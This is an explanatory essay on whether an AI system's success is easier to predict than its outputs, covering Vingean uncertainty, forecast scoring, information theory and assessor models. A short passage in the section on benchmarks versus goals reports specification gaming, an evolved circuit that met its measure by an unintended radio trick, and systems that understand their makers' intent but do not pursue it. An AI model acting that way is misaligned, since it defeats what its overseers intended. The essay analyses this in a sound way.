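# Predicting whether an AI system will succeed at a task versus predicting what it will output

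## Two things one can predict about an AI system

Before an AI system attempts a task, an observer can predict whether it will succeed, and can also predict what it will output, such as the number it will give, the chess move it will play, or the code it will write. Both are called predicting AI and are easy to confuse, but they require different knowledge. An argument older than today's language models holds that as AI systems become smarter than the people observing them, their success should become easier to predict and their actions harder to predict.

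A question from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, shows the difference. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 rows and 2025 columns, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Six of about 600 contestants solved it. The correct answer is 2112, but GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, confidently answered 4048, which is 2 × 2025 − 2, according to *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025).

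Someone who knew only the problem's reputation could have predicted that GPT-5 would fail. According to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, US team coach Evan Chen rated the problem's difficulty at 50, or "brutal", a rating he has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. Predicting failure from this rating requires no view about what GPT-5 will write. Predicting the output would have meant naming GPT-5's answer, 4048. That was feasible too, because 4048 is what Epoch AI describes as the naive guess, and a person can spot a tempting mistake without being able to solve the problem. If GPT-5 had been about to answer correctly, an observer without the answer key would have had to work out the correct answer, 2112, to predict the output.

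An *instance* is one task or question put to an AI system, such as the tiling problem. The *target model* is the system whose success or output is being predicted, here GPT-5. The *predictor* makes the forecast, and can be a person, a statistical model, another AI system or the target model itself. A *success prediction* is a forecast, made before the target model answers, of whether a grader will mark its answer correct. An *output prediction* is a forecast of the target model's answer, text or action. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting AI systems' results as a research area of its own, makes much the same distinction. Its "base problem" is the task that the AI system faces, and its "alt problem" is the task of estimating, from the instance, the system and the user, how good the result will be.

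### Success by whose standard

Whether a system succeeds at a task depends on the grader. A grader that checks only the final number would accept 2112 for the tiling problem. The olympiad also requires a proof, and MathArena, a project that tests language models on fresh competition problems, gave only one point for a construction that reaches the right number.

Graders also make mistakes. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions, awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. In June 2026 its makers released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Anyone forecasting scores on the old version was therefore partly predicting the effects of its errors.

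Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026, uses a stricter grader. A model succeeds only if it submits a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step, and the checker accepts it. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the conjectures under these conditions. A larger budget might have changed that figure, so the budget is part of the definition of success, along with the checker.

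Results can also vary from one attempt to the next. When the MathArena team assembled its hardest set, Apex, it ran four models four times each on candidate problems and kept those on which all sixteen attempts failed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 12 problems qualified and that another 48, on which at least one attempt failed, went into a reserve list. When a model solves a problem on only some attempts, the sensible prediction of success is a probability, and no predictor can do better than to get that probability right.

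### Vingean uncertainty

The claim that one can predict an AI system's success without predicting its actions is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as smart as a much smarter character to work out what that character would think of. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) generalised the point to history, saying that writers who tried to extrapolate technology past the arrival of superhuman intelligence felt "an opaque wall across the future".

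Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued that one can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a weak chess player watching the world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess at good moves, and so makes the same guess for both men in any given position. But the belief that Kasparov is the better player still yields a testable prediction, that he is more likely to win. The essay's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but is confident of arriving because the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the roads.

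Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped found, later gave these ideas names. Arbital's page *Vinge's Principle* states the principle this way: in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard case is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, when he was the reigning champion. If its programmers had known exactly where it would move in every position, they could have played at least as well as it did by making those moves themselves. In building a machine that played better than they could, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves. They did not give up knowing what it was trying to do, and the stronger they believed it to be, the surer they could be that it would win. *Vingean uncertainty* is this state of mind, in which an observer of a smarter agent is less sure of its actions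 and surer of their outcome. (Yudkowsky also argued, with a thought experiment about a randomised chess player, that such unpredictability is unlike mere noise.)

The principle on the Arbital page concerns predictors with limited means, since it includes the words "without machine aid". A reader's comment on the page objects that one could predict Deep Blue's every move by carrying out its calculations with pen and paper. That is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, as Kasparov recalled in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, so a person working on paper would never finish a game. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* includes the same restriction in its mathematical definition of unpredictability, which is the lowest expected error that any predictor within a given budget can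 reach. A fully deterministic system therefore has an unpredictability of zero for a predictor with no limits, but may have a high one for any other predictor.

The principle also fails in tic-tac-toe, where people already know perfect play, so a smarter player cannot surprise them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less competent than people can still surprise them by searching where they do not look. Surprising output is therefore weak evidence for Vingean uncertainty unless confidence in the outcome also rises.

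Later writers have tended to stress the difficulty of predicting actions. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, so how far it falls short of full accuracy has to be measured. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also addresses outcomes. It states that uncertainty about a system's actions grows with its capability, while its outcomes may stay predictable, and that this is already the case wherever a system outperforms people in its own domain.

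The original claim was about agents that pursue goals. A chess program has a win condition and the friend at the wheel has a destination, and the observer knows the goal in both cases. A language model answering a mathematics question may or may not pursue a goal. Applying the claim to it means treating the grader's mark, which comes from outside the model, as the equivalent of winning, and the text as the equivalent of the moves. Whether the claim still holds is an empirical question.

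### How to score a forecast

Only a set of forecasts can show how good a forecaster is, because a target model given an 80% chance of success may fail even when the forecast was good. The table below shows invented results for ten instances, six of which the target model solves, and the success predictions of three forecasters.

| Instance | Result (1 = correct) | Informed forecaster | Base-rate forecaster | Overoptimistic forecaster |
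|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Calibration error (ECE)** | | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

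*Discrimination* is the ability to tell successes from failures, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The informed forecaster gives the success a higher forecast in 12 of them and the same forecast as the failure in 10, so its AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

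*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The informed forecaster gave 0.8 to five instances, of which the model solved four, and 0.4 to the other five, of which it solved two, so the match is exact. The overoptimistic forecaster gave 1.0 where the model solved 80%, and 0.7 where it solved 40%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3 and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.25.

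The *Brier score* is the mean of (forecast − result)², so lower is better. Bad ranking and bad calibration both raise it. The overoptimistic and informed forecasters rank the instances equally well, but the overoptimistic one has the worst Brier score of the three.

The *base rate* is the target model's average success rate, here 0.6. A forecaster who predicts it every time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between questions at all, so good calibration alone is little evidence that a predictor can. The base-rate forecaster's Brier score is always r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, so it is close to 0 whenever r is close to 0 or 1. On the 68 Erdős conjectures, for example, a forecaster who gave GPT-6 Astra a 3% chance each time would score about 0.03. That looks much better than the 0.20 in the table, but it requires no idea which conjectures the model would solve. A Brier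 score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base-rate forecaster's score on the same instances.

### When the forecast comes, and what it covers

A success prediction comes before the answer exists. Checking an answer is usually easier, because the checker can look at the answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls prediction "anticipative" and checking "reactive". For example, when Wu and colleagues told GPT-5 to test its work with code on small grids, it found that its formula gave 6 tiles for a four-row grid where an exact search gave 5, and it dropped the formula. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's experimental olympiad model knew that it lacked the right answer to the tiling problem. If the model reached that judgment by trying and failing, as seems likely, it was also checking.

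Forecasting a system's average score is different from forecasting which tasks it will fail. SU-01, the system described in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), scored 35 points on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. It missed the sixth and last problem, on tiling, at the IMO and the second problem at the US olympiad. A forecast of 35 points would have been right both times but would not have identified the problem SU-01 missed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, so a passenger can predict fairly well from a map how the trip will go. For two others, no simple formula based on the road and fog captures when they fail.

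### The level claim and the trend claim

Vingean uncertainty suggests two separate claims about AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks. The *level claim* is that a given target model's success is easier to predict than its output. The *trend claim* is that this gap widens as the target model gets stronger while the predictor stays the same. The level claim could be true for every model even if the trend claim is false.

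Neither claim is simple to test, because success is easier to guess by chance than output. Success has only two possible values. In one competition that MathArena uses, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess at the output is right one time in a thousand, and the odds are far worse for a page of free text. In this crude sense, the level claim is almost certainly true. A fairer comparison measures how much each forecast improves on one that needs no insight, such as the base rate for success and the most common answer for output.

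Improvement can make a model's success harder to predict. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes, success is trivial to predict for a model that is always right. The same is true for a model that is always wrong. Between these extremes, a forecaster who relies on the base rate r faces uncertainty of r(1 − r), which is highest when r is 50%. For that forecaster, a model's success becomes harder to predict as its score on a benchmark rises from 3% to 50%, and easier as the score rises further. Deep Blue wins nearly every game against opponents it outclasses, so its success against them is easy to predict.

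Outputs can also become easier to predict as a model improves, contrary to the trend claim. On questions with one short answer, an improving model's answers match the answer key more often, so a predictor who has the key can predict them more easily. The claim is more plausible when the predictor lacks the key, or when many different outputs would succeed, as with proofs, programs and chess games.

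A clean test of the trend claim would keep the predictor and the set of instances fixed, use increasingly strong target models, and score forecasts of both success and output against their baselines for each model. Experiments that measure only one kind of forecast, or that upgrade the predictor along with the target model, provide less direct evidence.

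## What theory says about the gap between the two

Part of the level claim follows from arithmetic, without any experiment. Anyone who can assign a probability to each possible output on a given instance, and who knows which outputs the grader would accept, can predict the chance of success by adding up the probabilities of the acceptable outputs. The reverse does not work, because knowing that the chance of success is 80% is not enough to work out the text of the answer.

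### When the output fixes success

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. The entropy H(X) of an unknown X is the average surprise on learning its value, where the surprise of an event with probability P is log 1/P. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z.

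Let Y be the target model's output on an instance and S its success, either 1 or 0. For an ideal reasoner, two facts carry the same total information whichever comes first, an identity that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace to Claude Shannon's theory of information. In symbols, H(S) + H(Y | S) = H(Y) + H(S | Y). If the output fixes success, then H(S | Y) is zero, which leaves

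H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y | S).

The last term cannot be negative. An ideal predictor, which knows the answer key and never fails to see what follows from what it knows, is therefore at least as uncertain about the output as about success. The gap between the two is H(Y | S), the variety among outputs that get the same mark. (If the grader marks erratically, or also counts time or cost, the text alone no longer fixes success and the identity needs a correction.)

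The size of the gap depends on the kind of question. The table gives three invented examples, each with one model that is right half the time and another that is right 95% of the time. On the four-option question, each model's mistakes are split evenly among the three wrong options. The open-ended question has 1,024 acceptable outputs and 1,024 unacceptable ones, and the outputs within each group are equally likely.

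| Question | Accuracy | Uncertainty about success (bits) | Uncertainty about output (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Yes/no | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Four options | 50% | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Four options | 95% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended | 50% | 1.00 | 11.00 | 10.00 |
| Open-ended | 95% | 0.29 | 10.29 | 10.00 |

For a predictor with the answer key, there is no gap on a yes/no question, because predicting that the system will succeed also means predicting its output. The gap is large on an open-ended question, but most of it comes from differences between outputs that don't affect the score.

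In this table, the gap on the four-option question shrinks to a tenth of its size as accuracy rises, contrary to the trend claim that it should widen. The reason is that H(Y | S) averages the variety of the acceptable outputs, weighted by the model's accuracy p, and the variety of the unacceptable ones, weighted by 1 − p. If both varieties stay the same, the gap widens with accuracy only where there are more ways to be right than to be wrong, and it narrows on a question with one right answer and several wrong ones. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of AI systems trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. The competent ones all end up predicting blue, grey or black, and the ways of failing are more varied.

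### Predictors with limited means

Real predictors are not ideal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to think through. The paper calls this *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out.

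One fix is to define entropy relative to a predictor. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a predictor's uncertainty as the lowest average surprise that any model available to it can achieve. If every possible model is available, this equals Shannon's entropy. Restricting the set of models can raise this value but never lower it. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much usable information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for anyone else.

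For a predictor with limited computing time, success can be harder to predict than output. Finzi and colleagues prove that a fixed calculation can create uncertainty for such an observer. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited computing time is no more uncertain about the string than about the seed, but to a time-limited one the string looks random. Grading is also a fixed calculation, performed on the output, so it can create uncertainty in the same way. Suppose a program answers "prime" to every number on a list of 400-digit numbers, half of which are prime. A person without a computer knows every output in advance but can only guess whether each is right. Someone who knows a language model's habits but not the subject of the questions has a milder version of this problem.

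*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details nobody can predict without simulating every step. Some of these processes turned out to be predictable at a coarser level of description. Whether an AI system succeeds is a very coarse description of its output, so a limited predictor may well be able to predict success but not the output in any finer detail.

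Shannon's rule that the order of learning makes no difference fails too. Finzi and colleagues prove this assuming that one-way permutations exist, which are reshufflings that are easy to carry out and hard to undo. They also trained language models on records of chess games, some with the moves before the final position and others with the final position first. An ideal predictor would find both orders equally hard. The trained models found the position-first records harder, since these require inferring the moves from the final position instead of just updating the position after each move. The difference vanished at small computing budgets.

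A limited predictor can know more about the result of a chess game than its forecasts of the moves contain. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. An observer who is weak at chess might give 5% to each of 20 moves, which is uninformative but perfectly calibrated. Another player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. In any given position, the observer expects the same moves from both players, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

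Deep Blue tends to pick the good moves from among those the observer cannot tell apart, while RandomBlue picks among them at random. Even if the observer assigned 90% probability to Deep Blue's actual move at every turn, RandomBlue would match all the moves in a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked poor, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looked, whereas a poor-looking move from RandomBlue is probably just poor. An ideal predictor would have worked out Deep Blue's moves and derived the result from them. The limited observer is confident in the result because it knows that Deep Blue searches for winning moves and is good at finding them.

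However, unintelligent systems can also produce predictable results through unpredictable steps. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a ball in a pinball machine, which takes an unpredictable path but still ends up at the bottom. Similarly, a decent chess player facing an opponent who moves at random can't predict any of the moves but can be nearly certain of winning. A wide gap for a single target model is therefore weak evidence about its strength, and the evidence has to come from comparing target models of different strengths.

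### How often a weaker predictor can match a stronger model

Arbital's argument about Deep Blue is all or nothing: whoever could foresee every move could play as well. It leaves open how many moves a weaker player might foresee. For questions with one right answer, simple counting gives a limit. (The derivation that follows is new, though the idea behind it is the old one.)

Suppose that a target model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a predictor lists the answer it expects the model to give to each. The predictor could submit the same list as its own answers. If it can get at most 40 questions right, even using what it has learned by studying the model, then the list contains at most 40 correct answers. On the 95 questions the model gets right, every match is a correct answer, so there are at most 40 matches. The other five questions can add at most five more, so the predictor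 can match the model's output on at most 45 questions.

In general, let p be the target model's accuracy, a the best accuracy the predictor can reach, and m the frequency with which its guesses match the model's outputs. Matches on right answers cannot exceed a, and matches on mistakes cannot exceed 1 − p, so

m ≤ 1 + a − p.

With a = 0.4, m can be at most 0.9 when the target model is right half the time, and at most 0.45 when it is right 95% of the time. A forecaster who knows only that the model is good, and so always predicts success, is right 50% of the time for the weaker model and 95% for the stronger one. The ceiling on m equals this forecaster's accuracy when the target model's accuracy p is (1 + a)/2, or 0.7 in this example. Above that, no predictor with a = 0.4 can name the model's output as often as the forecaster is right about success.

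For single-answer questions, the inequality can also be written as 1 − m ≥ p − a, which means the share of outputs the predictor gets wrong is at least the difference between the two accuracies. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system it predicts, whereas the inequality gives only a minimum.

This is only a ceiling, though, and m can rise while the ceiling falls. To reach 0.9 for the weaker model, the predictor would have to foresee the exact form of every mistake the model makes. A less capable predictor might just give its own best answers. If its right answers are independent of the model's, and the two never make the same mistake, its match rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the weaker model and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the stronger one, so the stronger model is easier for it to match.

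Whether output becomes harder to predict thus depends heavily on how well the predictor foresaw the mistakes of weaker models. People may once have foreseen such mistakes in chess. In remarks on Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, published by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky recalled that people could describe early chess programs by their quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. Such descriptions stopped working as the programs improved. A chess master facing a modern program has little else to go on than how good each move is, and so can predict its moves only as well as he or she can judge them. This is testimony about one game, and mistakes in other fields may never have been so easy to foresee.

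The inequality places no limit on a predictor that is at least as accurate as the target model, because the ceiling is then 1 or more. This includes anyone who can run the target model, or an exact copy of it, and read off the answers. The inequality also doesn't limit anyone in a simple, closed domain such as tic-tac-toe. It still holds when a task has many acceptable outputs, because a predictor that matches an acceptable output has produced one, but it explains less of why outputs are hard to predict. A mathematician who can prove every theorem on a list has a ceiling of 1 but would almost never reproduce a model's proofs word for word.

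Soares and Fallenstein considered an AI system that designs a more intelligent successor. By the same argument, the system cannot check in advance what its successor would do in every situation. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly, and doing that reliably was an open technical problem in 2014.

### Knowing the answer, checking it, or neither

The value of a in the inequality is a summary, so two predictors with the same a can still differ in what they can do with an answer once they have it.

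On single-answer questions, a predictor that knows the right answers can match a model's output at least as often as the model is right, by predicting the correct answer every time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) reaches a similar result for agents that make decisions. It assumes that an agent always takes what it believes to be the best decision, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. An observer who knows what the agent is trying to maximise can then calculate what it will do in that environment. Here competence makes actions more predictable, the reverse of Vingean uncertainty. The two results are compatible because this observer can work out the best decision and Vinge's cannot.

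Other predictors can check an answer but could not have found it. An extreme case is the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another. The conjecture is that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole, so no two points land in the same place. In July 2026, mathematicians using the AI model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions for which this is false. The mathematician Terence Tao described it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Two short calculations are enough to check it. A determinant equals the constant −2, so the map is reversible near every point, and three different points all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is not reversible as a whole.

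Finding the map was harder than checking it. By Tao's count, the cancellation in the determinant looks like 1,299 equations holding at once, and a generic polynomial of the required degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so brute force was very unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report checking it with proof-checking software on 20 July, the day of the announcement.

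Being able to check a model's answers does not by itself let anyone make predictions about them. Before Fable's answer existed, a person capable of both calculations knew neither the map nor whether there was one to find. For the two-dimensional version, which was still open when Tao wrote, the same person could not have said whether a successful output would be a proof or a counterexample. By marking a model's past answers, however, a checker can learn how often it succeeds on problems of a given kind, without being able to solve any of them. That track record is enough to predict success but does not help predict the output, so Vingean uncertainty should be most visible for predictors who can check answers but not find them. A track record can also support a prediction of failure. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős conjectures would have justified a confident one for most famous open problems.

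A predictor that can neither find nor check answers needs an outside judge to decide whether they are correct. Proof-checking software serves about as well as the predictor's own checking would. If the judge is a panel of people or another language model, the predictor is forecasting what that judge will accept. Those forecasts can be very accurate even when the answers are wrong, and the predictor has no way to tell.

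### The base-rate effect

A track record gives the predictor a base rate, and the base rate alone can make success look more predictable as models improve. A forecaster who predicts the model's accuracy, p, for every question gets a Brier score of p(1 − p). When accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, that score improves from 0.25 to 0.0475, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about which questions the model will miss.

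This can hide a drop in forecasting skill. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.20 on the weaker model and 0.045 on the stronger one. The first score is a 20% improvement on the constant forecast for that model, while the second is an improvement of only about 5%, even though it looks much better. AUROC does not have this problem, but it is very noisy when there are few failures, and a model that is right 95% of the time fails only five questions in a hundred.

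The base-rate effect is more than an artefact. Confidence that Deep Blue will win comes largely from knowing how often it wins, and someone deciding whether to rely on a model is better off with one that is right 95% of the time. Whether anyone can tell which instances a stronger model will fail is a separate question that cannot be answered from base rates alone.

### Passing a benchmark and reaching a goal

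The most serious objection to testing Vingean uncertainty on benchmarks is that a benchmark measures whether an agent achieved the grader's goal, which may not be the agent's own. The chess argument in Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences justifies confidence only that a capable agent will achieve its own goal. The argument works only because Kasparov wants to win, since a strong player who was secretly trying to lose would lose.

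A system can succeed at a task with an output that nobody expected. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search program was tasked with building an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This counted as a success by the measure in use, but it was not what anyone had in mind. Greater intelligence does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein observe that people understand the function of sex in evolution and use contraceptives anyway. A system may likewise understand what its makers intended and not pursue it.

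Measuring a model's goals directly would settle the matter, but nobody yet knows how. The open problems listed in *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems, include defining goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them. One candidate approach treats an agent as maximising expected utility, and another treats it as actively predicting its own future.

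The level and trend claims, as defined for benchmarks, do not depend on the model having goals. A track record is the frequency of past successes, whatever produced them. The matching inequality requires only that the same output gets the same mark no matter who submits it. If a model's successes on a benchmark become easier to predict while its outputs become harder to predict, the trend claim is true of that benchmark even if the model has no goals.

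Relying on frequencies seems right as far as it goes, but a frequency justifies confidence only about similar instances. A passenger who knows that the driver wants to reach the airport can be confident without any record of earlier trips. Even a known goal may not be enough in new conditions, as Bellot and colleagues show with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer has complete data on the effects of both and knows which outcome the AI is maximising. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Everything observed so far is consistent with the AI believing that the first treatment is now worse than the second by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or better by up to 0.4, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. In other examples, an observer can rule out some decisions, which Bellot and colleagues call *weak* predictability,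 or all but one, which they call *strong* predictability.

Benchmark results can therefore confirm or refute the trend claim for graded tasks, but they cannot show that people can confidently predict what a powerful agent will bring about when nobody is sure what it is trying to do.

### Findings that would support or count against the trend claim

The best support would come from open-ended tasks that the predictor cannot solve itself. As target models improve, a fixed predictor should do worse relative to its baseline when it predicts the model's next step or choice of method, but do as well or better relative to it when it predicts success. It would also help to show that the predictor matches the model's behavior less often mainly because stronger models no longer make the mistakes it used to predict.

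The claim would be weaker if the AUROC for predicting success drifted towards 0.5 as models improved, because the remaining failures had no pattern the predictor could detect. It would also be weaker if output prediction kept pace with success prediction even when the predictor was much less capable than the model it was predicting. This second result would be evidence only on open-ended tasks, because on short-answer tasks the answer key alone can produce it.

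Several findings that look relevant would settle little. A Brier score that falls in line with p(1 − p) reflects only the change in the base rate. A falling rate of word-for-word matches may mean only that newer models write longer answers, so it is better to score predictions of a model's method or final choice than of its exact text. A match rate above 1 + a − p on single-answer questions would mean that a was underestimated, most likely because the predictor was tested before it had studied the target model. It would not be evidence against Vinge's principle.

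## Assessors trained on a model's test results

A track record contains more than a base rate, because it lists which questions the target model got right and which it got wrong, and a statistical model may be able to learn how the two groups differ. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the name *assessor* for a model that learns from such records. An assessor estimates

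R̂(r | π, μ),

the probability of a result r when a system with profile π faces an instance μ. On a test that marks answers right or wrong, this is the chance that r = 1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

An assessor predicts whether the target model will succeed without predicting its answer. Most of the assessors described below could not have done the target model's task themselves, so their results show how well a predictor can forecast success when it can neither find nor check answers. Assessors test only the part of the level claim that concerns success.

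### Building an assessor

To train an assessor, researchers first run the target model on many questions and grade its answers. They then describe each question with numbers called features. A feature can be as simple as whether the text contains a digit. A richer description is an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

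The builder then fits a classifier, which turns the features into a probability of success. Logistic regression, for example, gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Random forests and XGBoost instead combine many decision trees. Finally, the builder tests the assessor on questions outside its training data.

Every feature must be available before the target model writes its answer, but designs vary. ADeLe describes a question by how much of each ability it demands. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) takes its features from the target model's internal state just before the model starts writing. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) keeps the embeddings but uses a formula that compares a model's profile of abilities with what the question requires.

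### Small assessors for large models

The first assessors for language models predicted success at data wrangling, which means putting messy data into a standard form. A typical task is to turn "Jul 2nd, 2019 13:37:37 (EDT)" into 2/07/19 19:37:37 in Central European time. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) used results from four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and from 22 Google models.

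Zhou and colleagues' assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Its features were the size and type of the target model and 54 yes/no facts about each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contained an @ sign. They put all the models' results on a given question in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the assessor could have learned from one model's failure that a question was hard, and then received credit for predicting another model's failure on it.

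The forest was good at predicting when GPT-3 would reformat a date correctly, with an AUROC of 0.92, though it could not reformat dates itself. GPT-3's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the answer it had just written, scored only slightly higher, at 0.93, and required GPT-3 to produce the answer first. The forest made each forecast with only about 1,450 simple comparisons, while GPT-3 had up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training).

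Zhou and colleagues then used the forecasts to decide when GPT-3 was not worth running. They rejected all 5,340 questions with a forecast below 1%, about a fifth of the total. These included 46% of GPT-3's failures and less than 2% of its correct answers. By their counts, accuracy on the remaining questions was 69%, compared with 55% on the full set.

The lowest forecasts were too pessimistic, however. GPT-3 correctly answered 226 (4.2%) of the rejected questions, although the assessor had given each a less than 1% chance of success. The high AUROC may also be largely due to the design of the prompts, which contained between zero and ten worked examples. In an earlier test, the largest GPT-3 scored 56% with one example and almost 90% with ten. The number of examples in a prompt can be determined from the features, so part of the assessor's score could come from distinguishing prompts with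 many examples from those with few, rather than from identifying which dates or addresses were hard.

### Covering a new model with 100 questions

An assessor built for one model is of little use for predicting the next model's results, and grading thousands of answers from every new release is expensive. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reuse older models' results. They compared *specific* assessors, each trained on one target model's results, with a *generic* assessor trained on the results of many models.

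The generic assessor received features of the question and the target model's marks on a fixed reference set of about 100 questions. The marks describe the model, so to cover a new one, a user only has to run it on the reference set and give its marks to the assessor. The question features that most often worked best measured how similar the new question's embedding was to that of each reference question. With these features, the assessor can predict failure when the model has failed on similar reference questions.

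One of their tests used KindsOfReasoning, a collection of 37,529 questions from 22 datasets. The generic assessor was trained on results from older OpenAI models, up to versions of GPT-3.5. It then predicted the success of four versions of GPT-4, using each version's results on 100 reference questions. On new questions from the same datasets, it did almost as well as specific assessors trained on about 26,000 of GPT-4's own graded answers. Weaker models' patterns of success thus carried over to a stronger model, at least when the assessor also had the stronger model's 100 reference results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as more elaborate methods.

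Assessors did worse when the kind of question changed than when the model changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues held out whole areas, for example training on everything except arithmetic and then testing on arithmetic, and discrimination generally fell. Some assessors still worked fairly well on arithmetic, but at least one had an AUROC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. In other areas, even the specific assessors did poorly. The generic assessor sometimes did worse than one that didn't use the target model's marks, probably because it had learned quirks of its training datasets.

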